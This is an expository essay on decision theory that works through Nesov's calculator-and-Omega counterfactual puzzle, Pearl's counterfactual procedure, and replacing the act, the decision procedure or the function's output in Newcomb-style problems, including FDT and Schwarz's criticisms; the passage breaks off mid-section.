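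A student is taking a test that asks whether Q is even. Q is a complicated formula whose value is a whole number. The student can't calculate it and has no reason to expect one answer more than the other, but has a calculator that is right 99 percent of the time and makes its mistakes at random. The student types in the formula, the display shows "even", and the student writes *even* on the test sheet.

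Then Omega appears, a trustworthy, all-powerful being who often plays the predictor in forum discussions of decision theory. Omega asks the student to consider the counterfactual in which the calculator showed "odd" on the same occasion and with the same formula. In that counterfactual, Omega will write the final answer the student dictates on the test sheet, regardless of what the student would have written after seeing "odd". Nesov later clarified that Omega changes the sheet in every possible world where the calculator shows "odd". The student is 99 percent sure that Q is even and must decide whether to dictate *even*.

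In what follows, Even and Odd refer to the truth about Q, quotation marks show what the calculator displays, and italics show what goes on a test sheet. Before the student uses the calculator, there are four possibilities:

| | Calculator shows "even" | Calculator shows "odd" |
|---|---|---|
| Q is even | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Q is odd | 0.005 | 0.495 |

### Three ways to choose the answer

The student can keep the updated belief about Q and replace only the display. By Bayes' rule, P(Even | "even") is 0.495 / 0.5 = 0.99. The formula is the same in the counterfactual, and changing a display can't change whether a number is even. So with probability 0.99, *even* is the right answer there and the calculator that showed "odd" is wrong. One commenter gave this answer, called the problem easy and asked what the catch was. Nesov replied that the student should consider what evidence there is that the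 calculator is wrong. The student's belief that Q is even comes from a display, and in the worlds that Omega will change, that display showed "odd".

The student can also take into account how many worlds the dictated answer would reach. If Q is even, the calculator shows "odd" in only 1 percent of worlds, so dictating *even* corrects very few sheets. If Q is odd, it shows "odd" in 99 percent of worlds, so dictating *odd* gets nearly all the sheets right. Multiplying these shares by the updated belief about Q gives:

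*even*: P(Even | "even") × P("odd" | Even) = 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099

*odd*: P(Odd | "even") × P("odd" | Odd) = 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099

The two answers tie.

Finally, the student can use the probabilities that applied before the calculator showed anything:

*even*: P(Even) × P("odd" | Even) = 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005

*odd*: P(Odd) × P("odd" | Odd) = 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495

Out of 10,000 formulas like Q, the calculator would show "odd" for 5,000, of which 4,950 would be odd and 50 even, so *odd* is now 99 times as likely to be correct when the display shows "odd". If a correct sheet scores 100 points, dictating *odd* scores 99 on average, because every sheet then matches the display in its own world. Dictating *even* scores 50, because every sheet then reads *even* and half of such formulas are even.

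The three calculations differ in which displays they use as evidence about Q. The calculation that replaces the display uses only the "even" that the student saw, while the one with the prior weights uses only the "odd" in the worlds that Omega will change. The calculation that ends in a tie uses both, as if the student had typed in Q twice and got "even" once and "odd" once, and the two readings cancel out because they are equally reliable.

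This pattern doesn't depend on the 99 percent figure. If the calculator's accuracy is *c*, replacing the display gives *even* a weight of *c* and *odd* a weight of 1 − *c*. Using the prior gives *even* (1 − *c*)/2 and *odd* *c*/2. Counting both displays gives each *c*(1 − *c*), so they tie at any accuracy.

Updateless evaluation favours telling Omega to write *odd*. When the calculator shows "even", the student writes *even* under both policies, so those cases add 0.5 × 99 = 49.5 to each score. The student's choice matters only when the calculator shows "odd", which the observation has ruled out. Those cases add 0.5 × 99 = 49.5 if the student tells Omega to write *odd* and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 if the student tells it to write *even*, giving totals of 99 and 50.

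### The argument over 99 and 50

Nesov's main critic in the comments thought the two answers had the same expected score. The critic wrote that dictating *even* meant a 99 percent chance of doing better in 1 percent of worlds and a 1 percent chance of doing worse in 99 percent of them. The critic still preferred *odd* out of risk aversion, because it seemed better to be wrong in a small fraction of worlds than to take an equally small chance of being wrong in all of them.

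Nesov replied that attitudes to risk couldn't determine which solution was correct. They matter only if the student cares about the total across all worlds, perhaps because a quantum calculator makes all of them real. For a student who cares about a single test sheet, the critic's two options both give a 99 percent chance of a right answer.

Nesov also objected to the 99 percent figure, which is the probability that Q is even after updating on "even". He thought that using it in the counterfactual was the very mistake his puzzle was about. The critic replied that the observation wasn't needed, because someone could make the same decision before switching on the calculator, knowing that the display has a 99 percent chance of being right in whichever world Omega visits.

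After Nesov asked for formulas, the critic scored two strategies at 100 points per correct sheet. If every sheet follows the display in its own world, then:

U_not_replace = P("odd" and Odd) × 100 + P("even" and Odd) × 0 + P("even" and Even) × 100 + P("odd" and Even) × 0 = 99

Nesov agreed with this. For the strategy of replacing answers in other worlds, the critic wrote a longer formula. This is the half that covers an odd Q:

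P("odd" | Odd) × [P("odd" and Odd) × 100 + P("even" and Odd) × 100] + P("even" | Odd) × [P("odd" and Odd) × 0 + P("even" and Odd) × 0]

This comes to 0.99 × 50 = 49.5. The half for an even Q is the same with the parities swapped, so U_replace is also 99. Nesov couldn't see what step produced this formula. His own version was:

U_replace = P("odd" and Odd) × 0 + P("even" and Odd) × 0 + P("even" and Even) × 100 + P("odd" and Even) × 100 = 50

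The critic later admitted that it would have been much clearer to factor out P(Odd) and P(Even). The first bracket in the long formula covers every world in which Q is odd, so it equals P(Odd) × 100. With the same step for an even Q, the critic's formula becomes:

P(Odd) × P("odd" | Odd) × 100 + P(Even) × P("even" | Even) × 100 = 49.5 + 49.5 = 99

Nesov's becomes:

P(Odd) × 0 + P(Even) × 100 = 0 + 50 = 50

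Written this way, the formulas clearly score different strategies. The critic's formula scores the strategy of copying onto every sheet whatever the calculator shows in the world Omega visits. If Q is odd, Omega has a 99 percent chance of arriving in a world where the calculator shows "odd", and then every sheet is right. Nesov's formula scores the strategy of writing "even" on every sheet, which is right only if Q is even. The critic thought this strategy so stupid that it hadn't seemed possible anyone was discussing it.

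The two are easy to confuse because a student who has just seen "even" gives Omega the same instruction under both. Copying does better only if Omega might instead have visited a world where the calculator showed "odd" and copied *odd* from there. Nesov pointed out that, in his problem, the calculator in the visited world shows "even". He also asked where the critic's formula included the probability of Omega visiting each kind of world. The critic answered that it was implicit in factors such as P("odd" | Odd).

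So each calculation is correct for one version of the problem. Copying scores 99 if Omega visits a single world at random. If Omega comes only when the calculator shows "even", copying means writing *even* everywhere and scores 50. Nesov's wording supports his own reading, although people had already begun to comment when he added the clarification about which sheets Omega changes.

The critic also accused Nesov of holding an observation fixed without updating on it. Nesov replied that any thought experiment must set a boundary, the set of possibilities over which the agent adds up expected utility. His boundary included Omega's visits only to worlds showing "even", while the critic's included visits to both kinds of world. The critic then offered the game with two urns and a red ball as an example of the error. But the faulty calculation in that game leaves out what the red ball reveals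 about the urn. Nesov's formula includes the joint probability of every display with every parity, so it already accounts for what each display reveals about Q.

The critic later proposed a more useful test: updating on a fact is safe if it gives the same answer as an updateless analysis that leaves the fact open. Updating on "even" passes if Omega visits one world at random, since *even* and *odd* then tie whether or not one updates. It fails if Omega comes only when the calculator shows "even", since the updateless analysis then favours *odd*.

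### Ninety-nine white balls and one black

The critic offered a simpler game to defend the tie. An urn holds 99 white balls and one black ball, and the player wants white ones. The player can leave the urn alone or draw a ball at random and change all the others to match it, but must decide before drawing. The white balls stand for worlds where the calculator is right, and the ball drawn stands for the world Omega visits.

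Leaving the urn alone gives 99 white balls. Drawing gives 100 white balls with probability 0.99 and none with probability 0.01, which is also 99 on average. More generally, if a fraction *c* of the 100 balls is white, both options give an average of 100*c* white balls. A risk-averse player would leave the urn alone because the result is certain, while drawing gives all or nothing.

In a harder version, somebody secretly tosses a coin to decide whether white or black balls score points, then fills the urn with 99 balls of the scoring colour and one of the other. Leaving the urn alone and drawing still score 99 each. A player could also paint every ball white without drawing. This scores 100 if white scores and 0 if it doesn't, an average of 50, the same as Nesov's figure for writing *even* on every sheet. Drawing does better because the ball drawn is evidence of which colour scores.

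Updating does no harm in this game. Suppose the player draws a white ball and only then decides whether to change the other balls. White is the scoring colour with probability 0.99, so changing them scores 99 on average. Leaving them unchanged also scores 99, whichever colour counts. The tie in the student's case is therefore correct for an Omega that visits one world at random, even though the student has updated on the display.

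### Pearl's three-step counterfactual

Pearl's work on causation includes a standard procedure for questions about what would have happened. It combines conditioning with replacement. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the usual names of the steps:

1. *Abduction*: infer the hidden facts, by updating the probabilities of everything in the background on what actually happened.
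2. *Action*: replace the variable in question and delete the rule that normally sets it, as the do-operator does.
3. *Prediction*: work out everything else from the updated background and the altered rules.

*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) gives a numerical example. Suppose Z is the sum of X, Y and a hidden term, and someone observes that X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2. The hidden term must be −1. To find what Z would have been if Y had been 3, one sets Y to 3 and keeps X and the hidden term the same, which gives Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.

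In the calculator example, the hidden facts are whether Q is even and whether the calculator made an error. After seeing "even", the student gives probability 0.99 to an even Q with no error and 0.01 to an odd Q with an error. The action step sets the display to "odd" and deletes the rule that made it depend on Q and the error. The parity of Q doesn't depend on the display, so Q is still even with probability 0.99. Pearl's procedure therefore favours *even*, as does the calculation that replaces only the display, and for the same reason.

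*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) explains what happens when one of the steps is empty. If nothing is replaced, the procedure is ordinary conditioning. If the agent has observed nothing, it is an ordinary intervention. For the calculator, the three kinds of question have very different answers:

| What the student observes | What the student replaces | Probability that Q is even |
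|---|---|---|
| "odd" | Nothing | 0.01 |
| Nothing | The display, with "odd" | 0.5 |
| "even" | The display, with "odd" | 0.99 |

The top row matches the calculation that uses prior weights, since 0.005 / 0.5 is 0.01. A student who really saw "odd" would also have this belief. In the middle row, somebody sticks a label reading "odd" on the display before anyone has used the calculator, so the label gives no evidence about Q.

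Nesov's statement of the problem can support either of the other two rows. He wrote that the counterfactual differs only in the calculator's result and what follows from it, which sounds like Pearl's procedure. He also wrote that it consists of all possible worlds that fit the description, which sounds like conditioning. In Pearl's version, something interferes with the calculator to make it show "odd", but in the worlds Nesov asks about, the calculator shows "odd" in the ordinary way, usually because Q is odd.

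When commenters brought up Pearl's method, Nesov called it unhelpful for this puzzle. He thought facts should count as independent only if neither can be used to infer anything about the other, and that causal diagrams ignore such logical connections. But he added that even this idea was shaky here, because the puzzle calls the nature of logical knowledge into question.

### Changing the error instead of the display

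One commenter suggested that the problem was confusing because it didn't specify where the counterfactual world diverges from the actual one. The student should dictate *even* if Omega changes only the display, and *odd* if Omega fixes an error inside the calculator.

The advice about fixing an error is correct, but only because "fixes" implies that the calculator made an error, and a calculator that showed "even" by mistake was given an odd formula. Suppose Omega instead reverses what happened inside the calculator, causing an error if there was none and removing it if there was one. The display changes to "odd" in both cases, and Q is still even with probability 0.99. So changing the inner workings doesn't favour *odd* unless the student learns something from the kind of change.

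Omega could also leave the error to chance again. *What is a counterfactual?*, an elementary introduction to the subject, explains that one has to know which random elements stay the same, such as whether a player gets the same die roll or a new one. If the calculator runs again on the same formula, with a new chance of error, it can show "odd" because Q is even and it made a mistake, or because Q is odd and it didn't. The student's probabilities for these two cases are 0.99 × 0.01 and 0.01 × 0.99, so they tie again.

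| How the calculator comes to show "odd" | Probability that Q is even |
|---|---|
| Omega changes the display | 0.99 |
| Omega reverses whether there was an error | 0.99 |
| Omega fixes an error | 0 |
| The calculator runs again on Q and shows "odd" | 0.5 |
| The student starts again from the prior and sees "odd" | 0.01 |

Knowing how often a calculator errs may not be enough to answer questions like these. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* warns that the answers depend strongly on exactly how random noise enters the model. *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) has an example in which an input of 0 gives an output of 0. The mechanism might copy its input, in which case an input of 1 would have given 1, or it might always give 0, in which case an input of 1 would still have given 0.

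Calculators can differ in the same way. Suppose one calculator reverses the correct answer 1 percent of the time. Another freezes 2 percent of the time, equally often at "even" and at "odd", so it is right by luck in half of those cases. Both are right 99 percent of the time. Now the teacher reveals that Q was odd, so the "even" on the display was a mistake. If the student had typed Q + 1, which is even, the calculator that reverses answers would have shown "odd", while the frozen one would still have shown "even". Checking how often each calculator is right would not reveal this difference.

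### How Omega chooses what to say and where to go

Several commenters thought the student couldn't answer without knowing what rule Omega was following. If Omega always describes the opposite of what the student saw, hearing about a world where the calculator showed "odd" is no evidence about Q, and the student should stay 99 percent sure that Q is even. But if Omega ran a second calculator and would have reported whatever it showed, "odd" is a second reading, and the student's confidence should fall to 50 percent.

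Suppose a student initially thinks these rules equally likely, sees "even", and then hears Omega report "odd". The probability of that report is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198 if Omega uses a second calculator, and 1 if Omega always describes the opposite of what the student saw. The report therefore raises the probability that Omega always describes the opposite to about 0.98, and the student should still be about 98 percent sure that Q is even.

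This settles what the student should believe about Q, but the best instruction also depends on which worlds Omega visits and which sheets it changes. One commenter imagined that the counterfactual student faces the same choice with the parities swapped, so students who see "even" fill in the sheets of those who see "odd", and vice versa. If everybody dictates what their own display shows, each sheet gets the opposite of its own display and the average score is 1. If everybody dictates the opposite, each sheet matches its own display and the average is 99.

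| Omega's rule | Dictate what the display shows | Dictate the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Visits every world showing "even" and changes every sheet where the calculator shows "odd" | 50 | 99 |
| Visits one world at random and changes every sheet where the display is different | 99 | 99 |
| Visits every world and has each group fill in the other group's sheets | 1 | 99 |

A student who sees "even" and doesn't know which of the three rules applies should dictate *odd*, because dictating the opposite of the display never does worse in this table. The table assumes that each calculator produced its answer in the ordinary way. If Omega will simply change this calculator's display to "odd", dictating *even* is better.

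### Logical and observational knowledge

Nesov wanted the puzzle to contrast *observational knowledge*, which someone gets by looking at a calculator's display, with *logical knowledge*, which someone gets by thinking a thing through themselves. He asked why observational knowledge works in the student's own possible worlds but not in counterfactuals, and whether some of what we consider logical knowledge might also fail in some counterfactuals.

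He thought that updateless analysis gave a safe answer but didn't explain much. It treats the display as a reason to bet in a certain way, but in an obvious sense the student learns the answer by looking at the display. He meant his puzzle to explore how that knowledge works.

One commenter objected to how the calculations treat Q. A formula is either even in every possible world or odd in every possible world, so it seemed illegitimate to consider worlds of both kinds as if they all existed. Nesov answered that this is a standard tool for someone who doesn't know which is the case. An agent making a decision does something similar when it considers several acts, since it will perform only one.

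The student can also accommodate the objection by doing the calculation twice. If Q is even in every world, dictating *odd* makes 99 percent of the sheets right and dictating *even* makes all of them right. If Q is odd in every world, dictating *odd* again makes 99 percent right, but dictating *even* makes them all wrong. Averaging the two cases gives 99 percent for *odd* and 50 percent for *even*, as before.

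Other commenters doubted that there are two kinds of knowledge. One asked whether anything would change if the formula were a coin in a sealed box and the calculator a scanner that reports heads or tails. The numbers would stay the same. Nesov said he chose a formula because he wanted to compare observation with logical knowledge, which people don't usually think depends on where they use it.

Another commenter argued that all knowledge is like a calculator display. Even someone who works out whether 2 + 2 is even relies on the brain, an "imperfect wetware calculator". In a counterfactual where the brain gave a different answer, the person would still want the test sheet there to match that answer. Nesov partly agreed, but replied that people still have to use some particular way of reasoning to think about how their methods might fail, and that logic belongs at this level.

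An extra source of evidence makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that before using the calculator, the student works out a proof that Q is even. Such proofs are right with probability *r*, and their mistakes are unrelated to the calculator's. If the student has the same proof in the worlds where the calculator shows "odd", the weights there are:

*even*: r × (1 − c)

*odd*: (1 − r) × c

So *even* is the better answer when r is greater than c. If r is 0.999 and c is 0.99, the weights are 0.00999 and 0.00099, so the probability that Q is even is still about 0.91 where the calculator shows "odd". If r is only 0.9, the student should dictate *odd*. The result would be the same for a coin and two scanners of different reliability.

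On this account, the proof applies in the counterfactual because the student still has it there, while the original display doesn't because the counterfactual replaces it with a different one. If Omega had asked about worlds where the student's attempt at a proof gave the opposite result, the original proof wouldn't apply either, for the same reason. This explains why evidence can fail in a counterfactual without treating proofs and displays as different kinds of knowledge. It doesn't fully answer Nesov, because the student also needs arithmetic to compare these weights and must assume that it is sound in every world considered, including worlds where Q has a parity it couldn't really have.

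## What gets replaced: the act, the policy or the decision procedure

In the calculator problem, the right answer depended on which part of the calculator Omega changed. An agent's choice raises the same question, because the supposed change can be in the act or in whatever inside the agent produced it. The calculations of U so far replace only the act. Since a predictor examines the inside of the agent, replacing what produced the act can give different values for the same options.

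### Newcomb's problem with the decision procedure included

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* draws Newcomb's problem as a diagram of causes in which the agent's decision rule is a variable of its own. Call it D, for decision procedure. In a simplified version, the arrows are:

- D → act
- D → prediction → contents of the opaque box
- act and contents → payoff

No arrow connects the act to the prediction. They match because D influences both. The probability of a complete situation is:

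P(D) × P(contents|D) × P(act|D)

Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to have a one-boxing or a two-boxing procedure, and *p* is 0.99 as before. To replace the act, the agent deletes P(act|D). The chance of a full box is then 0.5 for either act, so the expected payoff is $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both.

To replace D, the agent deletes P(D) and keeps the other two factors. The box is full with probability 0.99 under a one-boxing procedure and 0.01 under a two-boxing procedure. The expected values are $990,000 and $11,000, the same as when the agent conditions on the act.

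Conditioning on the act and replacing D give the same values for two reasons. First, nothing in this diagram influences D, so setting D changes the probabilities of everything else exactly as learning D would. Second, the act reveals D. Suppose instead that the agent's hand slips one time in ten, and that the predictor forecasts only what the procedure will choose. Taking one box is then weaker evidence of a one-boxing procedure, and V(one box) falls to $892,000. Replacing D with a one-boxing procedure is still worth $990,100, including an expected $100 from slips in which the agent takes both boxes.

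Replacing D changes the prediction only if D includes the agent as it was when the predictor examined it, not just the agent's present brain. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, whether an agent buys a contract depends on whether the predictor has already made its forecast. The contract costs $300,000 and obliges the agent to pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes. Anyone who signs will take one box, because taking the second would lose $1,000 overall. In their model, a predictor that has not yet made the forecast sees the signature and always fills the box. The last column below adds the values by replacement if the predictor has already finished.

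| Plan | V, offer before the prediction | U, offer before the prediction | U, offer after the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, take one box | $700,000 | $700,000 | $200,000 |
| Sign, take both | $699,000 | $699,000 | $199,000 |
| Refuse, take one box | $990,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Refuse, take both | $11,000 | $501,000 | $501,000 |

A CDT agent would pay up to $499,000 to sign the contract if the offer came before the prediction. After the prediction, it would refuse to sign even for free, because the contract could only stop it from taking an extra $1,000. An EDT agent refuses at this price because it already expects to take one box. The contract lets a CDT agent physically change its own D before the prediction is made. An agent that replaces D in its calculations behaves as if it had signed, without having to pay.

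### Causes of the procedure and effects of the procedure

Replacing D and conditioning on it give different answers when something that matters to the agent also influences D. In the kitten example, the parasite makes people ill and inclines them towards petting, so the arrow runs from the parasite to D, and the joint probability factors as P(parasite) × P(D|parasite) × P(act|D). Replacing D deletes P(D|parasite), so the chance of infection stays at 0.5 whichever procedure the agent supposes it has.

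| Method | One box | Both boxes | Pet the kitten | Don't pet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the act | $990,000 | $11,000 | −7 | −2 |
| Replace the act | $500,000 | $501,000 | −4 | −5 |
| Replace D | $990,000 | $11,000 | −4 | −5 |

An agent that replaces D therefore takes one box and pets the kitten. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, defend this combination against Gibbard and Harper, who argued that a rational agent can't consistently take one box and also smoke in the lesion case. They argue that a CDT agent would bind itself to take one box if offered the chance before the prediction, but would not bind itself to refrain from smoking if offered the chance before the cancer spreads. So by the CDT agent's own standards, the two problems differ in a way that matters to a decision.

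Yudkowsky and Soares say the difference arises because a predictor models the agent and reasons about what the agent will do, while a lesion does neither. But a predictor can succeed without doing either. A commenter on the forum post *Decision theory* describes an Omega that looks only at the colour of a dot on the person's forehead. A red dot marks a mental fault that makes people answer "one box" to every question, and a blue dot marks a working brain. This Omega's record could look just like the one in Newcomb's problem, but its forecast doesn't depend on the person's reasoning. Replacing D leaves the forecast fixed, so taking both boxes is again $1,000 better.

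Predictors that use questionnaires, school records or statistics about similar people fall between these extremes. Such evidence partly reflects how the agent reasons and partly what shaped its reasoning. The agent needs to know how much of the predictor's accuracy comes from each to work out the value of replacing D. Conditioning on the act requires only the overall accuracy, provided the agent has no further evidence about its own case.

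One can also condition on D rather than replace it. This gives $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, but in the kitten example it treats having a procedure that recommends petting as evidence of infection, and so advises against petting. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* suggests that conditioning on the decision rule is probably an adequate substitute for Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, because the two seem to disagree only in cases like the smoking lesion, which philosophers suspect are badly defined. The suggestion depends on accepting that suspicion. According to the tickle defence, though, the disagreement may disappear anyway if the agent already knows what it wants.

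### Replacing the output of a function

D could mean a particular arrangement of neurons or circuits, or the mathematical function that they compute. In Newcomb's problem, replacing either changes the prediction if the predictor has scanned the agent. The difference appears in a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin. Yudkowsky and Soares give it these payoffs:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
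|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The twins sit in separate rooms with no contact, and no one scans either of them, but each knows that the other reasons in the same way. If one twin replaces her own physical procedure, the other twin's brain stays as it was, so defecting is $1,000 better whatever the other twin does. If she replaces the output of the function that both brains compute, both acts change together, so she compares $1,000,000 for cooperating with $1,000 for defecting.

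| What the agent replaces | Newcomb's problem | Dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Take both boxes | Defect |
| Its physical procedure | Take one box | Defect |
| The output of the function | Take one box | Cooperate |

*Decision theory* describes these three choices of variable and associates the last with *timeless decision theory*, an earlier proposal by Yudkowsky. Its diagrams have a node for the output of a mathematical computation, with arrows to the agent's act, an accurate predictor's belief and the acts of similar agents. The agent sets that node to each possible output in turn and works out the consequences.

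*Functional decision theory* (FDT) makes the same replacement. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems *subjunctively depend* on a function when both compute it. In their example, two calculators on opposite sides of the world each compute 6288 + 1048. Somebody who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other will too, though neither influences the other. The calculators' colours have no such dependence. If both happen to be pink, replacing one with a green calculator leaves the other pink. An FDT agent changes the output of its decision function and everything that subjunctively depends on that output, and keeps the rest fixed. These changes include the act's ordinary effects, which also depend on the output.

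Some readers of *Decision theory* disliked the mathematical node. One said that the phrase "platonic computation" had started to sound like phlogiston, and another preferred to relate the processes in two heads directly, without a third object. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they posit the function only to simplify the exposition and take no position on whether such objects exist. The calculation can do without the object, but it needs a rule for deciding when two processes are similar enough to change together, since a real opponent in a Prisoner's Dilemma may reason only partly as the agent does.

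Timeless and functional decision theory treat observations differently. The forum post *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes a timeless agent as updating on what it has seen, so in counterfactual mugging it departs from the plan it would have made beforehand. In the version of functional decision theory that its authors prefer, the agent chooses a whole policy.

Replacing D does not by itself produce the updateless answer. In transparent Newcomb, an agent that replaces D but still conditions on seeing the million compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and takes both boxes. It reaches the advance values of $990,010 and $11,000 only if it also stops conditioning on what it sees. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* therefore treats FDT as combining a change in the notion of causation with a change in the use of observations.

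The same paper uses D to repair a common statement of transparent Newcomb, in which the predictor fills the large box if it expects the agent to take one box. An agent could adopt the rule "take one box only if the million is missing", which would make every such prediction false. In the diagram, the arrows form a loop from the prediction to what the agent sees, then to the act, and back to the prediction. Letting the prediction depend on D removes the loop. The predictor then forecasts how the agent would respond to a full box, which the rule determines.

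### Supposing that a function returns something else

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a difficulty for any deterministic agent in a deterministic world. The agent's procedure will select exactly one act, so to evaluate the others, the agent has to imagine a world in which a deterministic part of the world behaves differently from how it actually does. They held that there was not yet a satisfactory theory of how to construct such worlds.

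Replacing the act avoids some of the problem by cutting the arrow from D and treating the act as if it had no causes. But a sufficiently detailed model of the agent contains transistors or neurons rather than a variable called "the act", so somebody must decide which of them to override. The choice can matter, for example in Soares and Fallenstein's case of an agent that might overheat, where some acts take more computation than others. A model that treats the act as a single node omits the information about heat.

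An agent that replaces the output of a function supposes something that contradicts mathematics. If a function returns "one box" for a certain input, it does so in every possible world, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336 in every possible world. Philosophers call the supposition that it returns "both boxes" a *counterpossible*, because it supposes something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of reasoning from counterpossibles, and call this the main drawback of their theory compared with CDT.

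An agent might try to avoid supposing a mathematical falsehood, that its function gives a different answer, by asking "what if I used a different function?" instead. It can use a different function without contradiction. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem has modelled the function the agent actually uses, so the forecast stays fixed unless the agent also supposes that the predictor forecasts as though that function gave the other answer. That means supposing the same mathematical falsehood again.

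Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about claims such as "the twin prime conjecture is false", even though either that claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison works for an agent that is still deliberating and doesn't yet know its own output, just as the student with the calculator didn't know whether Q was even and could consider both cases. It works less well once the agent has calculated what it will do. Mathematicians already know that 6288 + 1048 is 7336, and it is much harder to say what would follow if it weren't.

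The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. One concerns proofs by contradiction, where mathematicians suppose something false and accept whatever follows from it. Everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If suppositions in FDT work this way, supposing that the function returns "both boxes" would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars. The agent would then have no way to rank its options.

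To prevent this, the agent has to block some of the supposition's consequences, but then its probabilities no longer obey the usual rules. Presumably it stays certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false. So it gives probability 1 to the axioms and less than 1 to something they entail. This undermines Yudkowsky and Soares's claim to have borrowed Joyce's *representation theorem*, a proof that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if it maximised expected utility. Schwarz points out that Joyce's proof requires the supposed probabilities to obey the usual rules.

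Schwarz also asks how far the change should spread. Suppose the agent's function actually returns B for one problem and B′ for another. If the agent supposes that the function returns A for the first, may it still assume B′ for the second? If not, it might choose an act in one problem because of advantages that come from behaving differently in another. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the agent should change all and only the things that depend on its function. They leave open how it identifies those things, and Schwarz's question is whether its outputs for other problems are among them.

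An agent that replaces D also needs evidence about the results. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* compares ways to collect it. An agent that conditions on the act only needs records of what similar agents chose and received. An experimenter can test replacing the act by assigning acts at random, in a way the predictor can't foresee, much as the inspectors did in the casino. The experimenter can test replacing a physical procedure by assigning decision rules at random instead. Nobody could yet say in 2023, even in principle, what experiment would show the results of replacing a function's output.

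### Suppositions that are merely false

Schwarz doesn't see why the supposition has to be impossible. He suggests the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". This claim is contingent, since some possible agents choose A. Those agents may not follow FDT, but he thinks this doesn't matter. In Newcomb's problem, his supposition can give the same expected payoffs of $990,000 and $11,000, since a predictor who examines the agent responds to what kind of agent it is.

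The two suppositions can lead to different choices when another person uses the same function. In Schwarz's case *Procreation*, a man knows that having a child would make him miserable, but he values existing even if miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose existing is worth 100 to him, the misery costs 10, and there is an even chance that his father used the same function. (If not, his father would have had a child anyway.)

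If the man supposes that the function returns "no child", there is an even chance that he was never born, so having no child is worth 50. Having a child is worth 90, so FDT recommends it. If he supposes only that he himself is the kind of man who has no child, his father's choice stays the same, so having no child is worth 100 and is the better option. This narrower supposition avoids the FDT answer, which Schwarz finds strange. But it also leaves a psychological twin's choice unchanged, which removes the argument for cooperating, unless the agent also supposes that the twin is the same kind of agent.

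*two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* applies a similar idea to a robot that can read its own program. The robot learns that its source code is A and then does X. Later it simulates A and confirms that A does X in that situation. To say that it could have done Y while keeping the code fixed, the robot must imagine A returning Y, which is impossible. The post proposes that the code varies with the policy, so if the robot had done Y, it would have had some other code, B, and would have seen B when it looked.

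This proposal removes the contradiction by dropping an assumption about time that people normally make without noticing. What an agent has seen by noon usually depends only on what it did before noon, but here the code the robot reads at noon also depends on what it will do afterwards. If the code were different, the programmers would have written something different, and earlier events would differ too, back to their reasons for writing it.

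In the comments, a critic objected that the most probable world in which the robot behaves differently may be very unlike the real one. Suppose a robot has learned from long experience that the left path pays 10 and the right path pays 5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a program that would go right despite that experience. Perhaps such programs are common only in worlds where the right path pays 100. The robot would then go right for a payoff that exists only in those worlds. The post's author replied that imagining a payoff-maximising program that goes right anyway is even stranger, since a program that isn't a maximiser is easy to imagine.

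Conditioning has the same weakness. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent choosing between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. Anyone who learned that she had picked the $1 would suspect a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who pays $1,000 for $1 bills. That inference is a sensible explanation of her choice, but it gives her no reason to take the $1. According to the forum post, policy-dependent code would probably have much in common with EDT, because both treat what sort of agent one is as depending on one's policy. To stop the supposition from spreading backwards to the programmers and their world, the agent must cut the arrows into D, which is replacement again. It then needs some other way to decide which program to put there.

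The post's other alternative is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened. Before acting, the agent is uncertain what it will do, and it can look for sentences of the form "if I do X, then Q" that it can prove. But logicians count such a sentence as true whenever its first half is false. An agent choosing between $5 and $10 might become certain that it will take the $5. "If I take the $10, I will get nothing" then counts as true, so the agent takes the $5, which makes its belief correct. The author had previously denied that there is such a fact but now preferred policy-dependent code, while conceding that it was not yet a worked-out theory.

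### Conditioning on the next act or on the whole plan

Conditioning also requires the agent to specify which fact it supposes. An agent that will act several times can condition on its next act alone or on everything it plans to do. Everitt and colleagues define a version of EDT for each. Here *h* is the history, *a* is the next act, *e* is what the agent observes next and π is its plan for all later acts.

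- The *action-evidential* value weights each possible observation by P(e|h, a).
- The *policy-evidential* value weights it by P(e|h, a, π).

These were the two columns for V in Newcomb with looking, where both versions chose not to look. Everitt and colleagues extended the kitten problem into one where the two versions choose differently.

Half the population has the parasite. The agent can pay a doctor's fee of 4 to remove it, which ends the problem at a value of −4. An agent that skips the doctor may meet a kitten, which always appears to healthy people but appears to only 20 percent of infected people. As before, 80 percent of infected people and 20 percent of healthy people pet the kitten, petting is worth 1 and the parasite costs 10. Out of 1,000 people who skip the doctor, the numbers are:

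| | No kitten appears | Kitten, pets it | Kitten, doesn't pet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 400 | 80 | 20 |
| Healthy | 0 | 100 | 400 |

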